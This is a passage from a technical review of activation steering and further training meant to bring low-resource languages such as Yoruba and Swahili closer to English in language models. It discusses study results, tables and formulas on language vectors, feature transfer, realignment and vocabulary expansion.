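English directions for sentiment and logical reasoning have transferred better in some models. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) subtracted the average hidden state of negative words from that of positive words. They then steered three small models while the models continued neutral sentences in 11 languages. A continuation succeeded only if it had the intended sentiment and stayed in the right language. The table shows the percentage of continuations that succeeded with the English direction.

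| Language | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95.0 | 44.5 | 66.4 |
| Indonesian | 82.3 | 42.9 | 38.6 |
| Hausa | 54.6 | 1.8 | 9.3 |
| Javanese | 37.8 | 10.2 | 4.7 |
| Sundanese | 25.6 | 4.7 | 7.5 |

Steering directions found in English transfer fairly well to Hausa in Gemma but hardly at all in Qwen. A direction computed from word lists in all 11 languages raised Gemma's success rate in Hausa to 58.9%. Laurent and colleagues recommend such combined directions for low-resource languages, but in Llama the combined direction did slightly worse than the English one in Javanese and Sundanese.

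Strong steering sometimes made the output incoherent, which the researchers attribute to differences in scale. In Gemma, the hidden states for Javanese have a length of about 2,000, while the combined steering vector has a length of about 5,000. A steering strength that suits English can therefore overwhelm the content of a Javanese sentence.

Sentiment is also an easier test than refusal, because the goal is to shift every continuation in the same direction, either more positive or more negative. A refusal direction has to affect harmful requests and leave harmless ones alone. In the invented example, adding 4 to every projection would succeed completely if the goal were only to raise them all to at least 6.

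Logical reasoning does require the model to treat inputs differently. Maraia, Ranaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Generalize Across Languages?*, used syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. Models often judge these by whether the conclusion sounds plausible instead of whether it follows. The most reliable of their methods first applies a probe trained on English to decide whether an argument is valid. It then moves the hidden state h towards C, the average for English arguments of that kind that the model judged correctly:

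h′ = h + α(C − h)

The table gives averages over nine other languages, where guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Accuracy of the English probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65 | 83 | 87 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67 | 82 | 92 |
| Mistral 7B | 60 | 72 | 81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 77 | 83 |

When the probe was right, the steered models answered correctly at least 97% of the time on average, so Maraia and colleagues identify the probe as the bottleneck. This also means that the probe makes much of the logical judgement and the steering mainly passes it on to the model. The high accuracy therefore shows that an English probe for validity transfers well, but it is weaker evidence that steering improves the model's own reasoning.

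Six of the nine languages, all except Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, have plenty of text, so the averages mostly describe high-resource languages. The method would probably do badly in a language where the English probe fails. Said and Shock's English probe was no better than chance on Yoruba in Gemma 4. If a validity probe did equally badly on Yoruba in that model, the method would push about half of the Yoruba arguments towards the wrong answer.

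## Can steering or further training bring these languages closer?

Steering and further training can both move a language's hidden states closer to those of English, but accuracy usually rises by only a few percentage points. Steering changes the hidden states while the model runs, whereas further training changes the model's weights. Most of the steering evidence for African languages comes from Swahili. One steering study that includes Yoruba found average gains of at most 1.3 points in low-resource languages.

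### What a language vector can repair

A *language vector* is the average difference between the hidden states of translations at one layer. For English sentence vectors x and their Yoruba translations y,

v = average(x − y) = mean(X) − mean(Y)

This is the offset between the two languages with its sign reversed. Adding v to every Yoruba hidden state moves the Yoruba average exactly onto the English one. The arrangement of the Yoruba sentences stays the same, because v cancels out of the difference between any two of them:

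(y₁ + v) − (y₂ + v) = y₁ − y₂

The average squared distance between translations therefore splits into two parts:

average ‖x − y‖² = ‖mean(X) − mean(Y)‖² + average ‖(x − mean(X)) − (y − mean(Y))‖²

A language vector removes the offset (the first term) but not the difference in structure (the second term). The three imaginary languages in the worked example show both extremes.

| Average squared distance from English | Shifted | Rotated | Merged |
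|---|---|---|---|
| Before adding the language vector | 50 | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| After adding it | 0 | 2.67 | 0.33 |

The vector fully corrects the shifted language. It has no effect on the other two, because their averages already match the English average, so v is zero. Yoruba in Gemma 4 has a Procrustes score of 0.60 even after centring, so much of its distance from English would remain after adding a language vector.

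### Steering towards English

Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering*, learned vectors that move other languages towards English at a single layer. One of their two training methods minimises the average of ‖y + v − x‖² over v. The solution is the language vector itself, so this method amounts to removing the offset.

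The other method looks at the model's responses instead of its hidden states. For each question it takes a response e in English and a response t in the other language, and minimizes

loss = −log σ( β [ log( p_v(e) / p(e) ) − log( p_v(t) / p(t) ) ] )

Here p is the probability the model normally gives a response, p_v is the probability with v added, σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the training. The loss falls when v makes the English response more likely and the other response less likely. The full method also trains −v to have the opposite effect.

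The table gives accuracy for Aya23-8B, averaged over ten languages. MGSM consists of school mathematics problems, XCOPA tests cause and effect, and XNLI tests whether one sentence implies another. M3Exam contains exam questions, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Method | MGSM | XCOPA | XNLI | M3Exam | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 32.6 | 81.6 | 49.9 | 46.9 | 45.3 |
| Google Translate into English | 37.6 | 83.9 | 52.4 | 49.4 | 50.7 |
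| Five examples in the prompt | 36.1 | 84.5 | 59.8 | 42.5 | 30.9 |
| Vector trained on hidden states | 35.7 | 81.6 | 50.5 | 47.4 | 47.6 |
| Vector trained on responses | 38.6 | 86.1 | 58.5 | 52.7 | 49.0 |

The vector trained on responses does slightly better on MGSM than translating the questions into English. In Llama-2 7B, however, it raises the score from 19.6 to 22.9, which is below the 25.0 achieved with Google Translate.

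Removing the offset explains only part of these gains. In Aya, the vector trained on hidden states achieves about half of the response-trained vector's improvement on MGSM, none of it on XCOPA, and less than a tenth on XNLI and M3Exam. Most of the benefit on XCOPA, XNLI and M3Exam must therefore come from something else learned by training on responses. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the difference to more direct feedback during training. They also report that both learned vectors beat a simple average difference. This is odd for the vector trained on hidden states, which should equal that average if trained long enough on the same data.

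Mahmoud and colleagues applied vectors made for nine languages to English MGSM questions in Llama-2, and accuracy fell every time, from 32.0% to between 24.8% and 31.6%. The vectors are therefore unlikely to improve mathematics in every language, and a model would have to identify the language of a question before applying one. The researchers say that the harm grows with a language's distance from English, but their Llama-2 scores don't fit this well, since the Bengali vector lowered accuracy less (to 30.8%) than the German one (to 26.8%).

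They also found that a vector works best when the training questions resemble the test questions, and that it transfers better between similar languages. They see the fixed direction as a limitation and suggest learning a different vector for each token.

### Moving the English examples instead

Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, steered in the opposite direction. They gave a model six worked examples in English, followed by a question in another language. Their language vector runs from English to the language of the question, and they usually added it to the hidden states of the examples, leaving the question unchanged. If a constant offset between the languages makes the examples less useful, moving the examples closes the gap just as well as moving the question would.

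They tested three models and 19 languages. These are some of the MGSM results for Llama 3.1 8B, with accuracy in percent. The random vectors have the same length as the language's own vector. The last column gives the accuracy when the examples are in the language of the question.

| Language | English examples | With language vector | With random vectors | Examples in the same language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
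| Basque | 32.1 | 36.9 | 33.7 | 52.4 |
| Swahili | 56.0 | 65.5 | 61.5 | 66.7 |
| Bengali | 57.1 | 61.9 | 59.9 | 58.3 |
| Thai | 57.1 | 61.9 | 57.1 | 59.5 |
| Galician | 64.3 | 73.8 | 65.5 | 77.4 |
| German | 66.7 | 75.0 | 68.7 | 71.4 |
| Spanish | 77.4 | 76.2 | 76.2 | 78.6 |
| Average of 12 languages | 61.0 | 65.9 | 62.4 | 68.2 |

Each random-vector score is an average over three vectors. The other scores for individual languages are all multiples of 1/84, so each language had 84 test questions. Swahili's gain is therefore eight questions and Basque's is four. The average gain is more reliable. It was 5.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0 to 7.8, when Kirtane and Huang repeated the experiment with three random seeds. In the two Qwen 2.5 models, the gain on MGSM was just under three points.

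Random vectors produce 1.4 points of the table's 4.9-point average gain, and more than half of the gain in Swahili. This may be because the researchers tried 96 combinations of settings for each language (six layers, four strengths and four sets of token positions) and kept the one that did best on separate validation questions. With that many attempts, even a random vector will sometimes help. But a language's own vector still does better on average than a random one or the vector of the closest other language (63.6%), so part of the effect depends on the language.

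With the vector, English examples are almost as useful for Swahili questions as Swahili examples. For Basque questions, the vector raises accuracy by only five points, while Basque examples raise it by 20. When the model translates the examples into Basque itself, accuracy reaches 45.2%, also well above the result with the vector. Adding a constant vector seems to replace much of what Swahili examples provide, but much less of what Basque examples provide.

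### Transferring features from English

A vector can also target reasoning rather than a whole language. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, suspected that models already have the reasoning steps they need for a Swahili problem but activate them too weakly. They used sparse autoencoders to find those steps:

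1. Collect problems that the model solves in English but not in the other language.
2. Record the most active feature at each token of both answers.
3. Keep features that appear in the English answers and never in the others, then discard the most frequent half and the rarest tenth.
4. For each remaining feature f, compute w_f, its average activation in correct English answers minus that in correct answers in the other language.
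5. While the model writes its answer, add α(w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …) to the hidden state at layer 20 for every new token.

The share of the gap that this closes is

recovery = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (English accuracy − accuracy before)

| Model and test | Language | Before (%) | After (%) | English (%) | Recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, MGSM | Thai | 78.4 | 82.4 | 89.6 | 36 |
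| | Korean | 76.4 | 78.4 | 89.6 | 15 |
| | Swahili | 75.6 | 79.2 | 89.6 | 26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MGSM | Thai | 80.4 | 82.0 | 95.2 | 11 |
| | Korean | 79.6 | 80.0 | 95.2 | 3 |
| | Swahili | 15.2 | 19.6 | 95.2 | 6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, psychology | Swahili | 8.3 | 10.3 | 57.3 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, psychology | Swahili | 15.3 | 17.4 | 59.9 | 5 |

Steering closes about a quarter of the gap in a model that already handles Swahili mathematics fairly well. It does little for Qwen, which solves fewer than one in six of the Swahili problems. On the psychology questions, steering improves Gemma's Swahili score only to the level of guessing among ten possible answers. Song and colleagues conclude that models fail to activate abilities they have. This is plausible for Gemma's mathematics but explains little of Qwen's failure in Swahili.

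Their control experiments used a harder mathematics test of 311 problems. Adding the selected features raised Gemma's accuracy by 1.0 points in Thai, 3.2 in Korean and 3.5 in Vietnamese. Adding random features lowered it slightly in Thai and Korean but raised it by 4.1 points in Vietnamese. The results were clearer when features were suppressed. Suppressing the selected ones lowered English accuracy from 56.9% to between 50.2% and 54.0%, while suppressing random ones lowered it only to about 55%. So the features do contribute to reasoning in English, but it is less certain that adding them is what helps the other languages.

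Song and colleagues also examined 28 of the features they used for Korean. They found that 25 of them respond to both English and Korean text, typically more weakly to Korean. The weaker response to Korean resembles the activation gap that Sin and colleagues measured in Gemma-2-2B.

The choice of autoencoder may limit the method in low-resource languages. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compares autoencoders trained on English Wikipedia with otherwise identical ones trained on Wikipedia in many languages. In Gemma 2 9B, the multilingual ones gave better control over the output language and better translations, though the advantage was smaller in Llama 3.1 8B. An autoencoder trained on little Swahili or Yoruba may lack features that matter in those languages.

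### Making a model write in a chosen language

If a language vector captures what distinguishes Swahili from other languages, adding it should make a model answer in Swahili. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests this in 32 languages, with 70 open questions that native speakers checked in each language. A method's score combines F, the share of answers in the intended language, with R, a rating by another language model of how relevant and coherent the answers are:

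score = 2FR / (F + R)

The table compares language vectors with simply adding an English instruction such as "Respond in German" to the question.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, instruction | Llama 3.1 8B, vector | Aya Expanse 8B, instruction | Aya Expanse 8B, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 70.6 | 95.4 | 98.5 | 96.0 |
| Chinese | 60.4 | 97.6 | 98.1 | 94.5 |
| Swahili | 83.8 | 49.8 | 64.6 | 47.4 |
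| Kazakh | 63.7 | 42.1 | 56.5 | 23.4 |
| Georgian | 80.3 | 32.9 | 53.9 | 30.9 |
| Maltese | 68.7 | 15.6 | 82.5 | 44.4 |
| Tibetan | 33.5 | 8.5 | 7.8 | 16.7 |
| Average of 32 languages | 67.7 | 84.5 | 90.2 | 83.1 |

In Llama, vectors work much better than instructions on average, and the paper presents this as its main result. But instructions work better for all five lower-resource languages in the table. In Aya, instructions work better on average, and Tibetan is the only one of the five for which the vector works better.

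Llama can answer in Swahili when instructed to, and does so 96% of the time, compared with 52% with the vector. The instructed answers are also more relevant. A lack of data for computing the vector probably doesn't explain the gap, since the researchers used 10 million tokens per language. However, they scaled all the vectors to the same length and used one layer and one strength for every language in each model. Settings that suit German could be wrong for Swahili, just as a threshold calibrated on English fails for other languages.

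The best layer may be predictable. *Multilingual Steering by Design* proposes to compute, at each layer, how strongly the language vectors correlate with one another, and then the share of that correlation pattern that lies along its main direction:

f = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N)

The λ values are the eigenvalues of the table of correlations between N languages, largest first. If f is close to 1, the languages have nearly the same vector, and steering can't pick out one of them. If f is low, they have so little in common that steering damages the text. The paper recommends layers where f is about one half. But the rule gives one answer for all the languages, so it would not show if Yoruba needed a different layer.

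### Do languages with more room gain more?

A language with low accuracy has more wrong answers to correct, so it could gain more from steering even if steering works equally well in every language. Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) suggest this explanation for their results in *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*. They tested models on idioms in 18 languages and dialects, including 101 in Yoruba. Each of their steering vectors is the difference between average hidden states for questions that require reasoning and for questions that require recall, so the vectors don't separate languages.

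Averaged over tasks, Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.14 to 0.25 points in high-resource languages and 0.59 to 0.64 in low-resource ones. The largest gain in Qwen 3 4B was 1.26 points, also in low-resource languages.

These figures are small enough for chance to matter. Almheiri and colleagues tried every second layer, 15 in Llama, and reported the best one for each language and task. If steering only shifted each score at random, with a standard deviation of half a point, the best of 15 independent layers would still show an average gain of about 0.9 points. Neighbouring layers are not independent, so the gain from chance would be lower. But choosing the best layer probably inflates the results more for the low-resource languages. Most of them have about 100 idioms each, so one changed answer changes the score by about a full point, while the high-resource languages have 115 to 300.

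Other results only weakly support the idea that languages with lower starting accuracy gain more. Across the 12 languages that Kirtane and Huang tested on MGSM with Llama, the correlation between starting accuracy and gain is about −0.2. Basque started lowest and gained less than German. In Qwen, Swahili gained more points on MGSM than Thai or Korean did, but its gain of 4.4 points is very small compared with the gap of 80.

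Room to improve also helps only if the model has some ability to build on. On a sample of the Yoruba idioms, native speakers answered 96% of questions correctly, while the best open model answered 23%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. A small push to the hidden states is unlikely to supply the meaning of an idiom that the model never learned. None of the other steering experiments with results for individual languages included Yoruba.

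### Training against crowding

Further training can change the structure that a language vector leaves alone. Meyer and Buys, who had found that the hidden states of low-resource languages tend to crowd together, tested whether spreading them out improves performance. They continued training their nine models on text in ten African languages and added a penalty for high cosine similarity. In its general form, such a penalty is

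loss = prediction error + λ × average cos(h_i, h_j)

where h_i and h_j are hidden states of different tokens and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The model has to predict the next token well while keeping its hidden states from all pointing the same way.

The crowding dropped sharply, but accuracy rose only slightly, and only in the larger models. If crowding were the main reason for poor performance in these languages, reducing it this much should have helped more. The crowding may mostly result from the models having seen little text in these languages.

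Another possible reason is that a model can lower its average cosine without separating sentences any better. In the worked example, moving the shifted language's points back to the centre would lower its mean cosine from 0.99 to −0.47 but leave the distances between its sentences unchanged. A penalty based on cosine can therefore reward a model for removing an offset, even though this does not separate sentences that the model has merged.

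Sin and colleagues obtained a similar result in Gemma-2-2B, where the internal measure improved far more than the model's answers did. They fine-tuned the model, by training a small set of added weights, to respond more strongly to the languages that activated its features weakly. Activations rose by more than 80% in Malayalam and Hindi, but scores on standard tests improved only modestly.

### Training on translations

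*Realignment* uses translated sentences to train the match between languages directly. A common version compares each English sentence x_i with its own translation y_i and with the translations of other sentences:

loss = −log( exp(cos(x_i, y_i) / τ) / Σ_j exp(cos(x_i, y_j) / τ) )

The sum runs over all the translations in the batch, and τ controls how heavily the closest wrong ones count. The loss is low only if x_i is clearly more similar to y_i than to the other translations. Without the wrong translations in the sum, a model could reach a perfect score by giving every sentence the same hidden state. Unlike a language vector, realignment can correct a rotation, and it can also push merged sentences apart.

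This training requires reliable translations, which are scarce in Yoruba. It also targets the same property that the sentence-matching test measures, so a higher matching score afterwards does not prove that the model understands more, which only a separate task can show.

Training a model to translate may have a similar effect. Mahmoud and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 7B to translate from English into other languages and found that its hidden states became more consistently aligned with English from layer to layer. They regard this as a gradual version of what their steering vectors do at one layer. Training can also push languages apart, as it did when Wilie and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics.

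### Adding words to the vocabulary

In *vocabulary expansion*, developers add whole words and common word parts from a language to the tokenizer's list of tokens. They often start each new token's vector as the average of the vectors for the pieces it replaces, then continue training the model. If a Yoruba text shrinks from 40 tokens to 25, the same number of training tokens covers 60% more text, and the model's early layers have fewer word fragments to combine.

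However, the new tokens need training text of their own. Suppose a developer adds 10,000 Yoruba tokens and has 30 million tokens of text, about the size of Akpobi's Yankari corpus. If the most common token occurs twice as often as the second, three times as often as the third, and so on, the rarest will occur only about 300 times. Adding more tokens to the vocabulary shortens the tokenized text further but leaves fewer examples of each new token. Inconsistent spelling makes this worse, because the composed, decomposed and unmarked forms of a word would each need a token.

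Experiments by von Rad and colleagues suggest that a better vocabulary would bring a language closer to English without making English text more useful for learning it. However, they trained their models from scratch, so they did not have to fit new tokens into an already trained model.

### What a language could lose

Moving a language towards English could also remove information the model should keep, including which language it is using. In the Llama tests in *CLaS-Bench*, adding the vector for English made the model answer in English 96% of the time, whatever the language of the question. The difference between two languages' averages therefore helps determine which language the model writes. The response-based training that Mahmoud and colleagues used directly rewards English responses. Switching to English would not lower the score on a mathematics test that counts only the final number,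 but a Yoruba speaker with little English would be unable to read the answer.

This loss is avoidable. Song and colleagues automatically checked the language of their steered answers and found that the models mostly kept writing in the language of the question. Kirtane and Huang usually move only the English examples and leave the question unchanged.

Cultural content is harder to protect. A Yoruba speaker who asks which number to call in an emergency probably wants the Nigerian one, so the best answer may not match the one for the same question in English. If training makes the hidden states of the two questions identical, the later layers can't produce different answers. Idioms raise a similar problem, because an English version can preserve either the words or the meaning. When Almheiri and colleagues had GPT-5 write dialogues around Yoruba idioms, annotators had to rewrite almost all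 of the text. Using the uncorrected text to align Yoruba with English would train the model on GPT-5's errors.

Said and Shock measured Africa-versus-West directions in Gemma 4. Realignment would tend to replace the African languages' version of this direction with the English one. That could do harm, depending on what the African version contains, though it may partly reflect translation style.

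The accuracy gains in these steering studies are weak evidence about whether steering makes a model lose local knowledge, because most of the tests have the same correct answer in every language. M3Exam is a partial exception, since its questions come from real exams in different countries and some depend on local knowledge. Aya's average score on it rose from 46.9% to 52.7% when Mahmoud and colleagues steered the model towards English, so a model does not always lose its local knowledge when it moves closer to English. A stricter test would use questions whose correct answer depends on the language, before and after steering, and count how often the model switches to the answer it gives in English.
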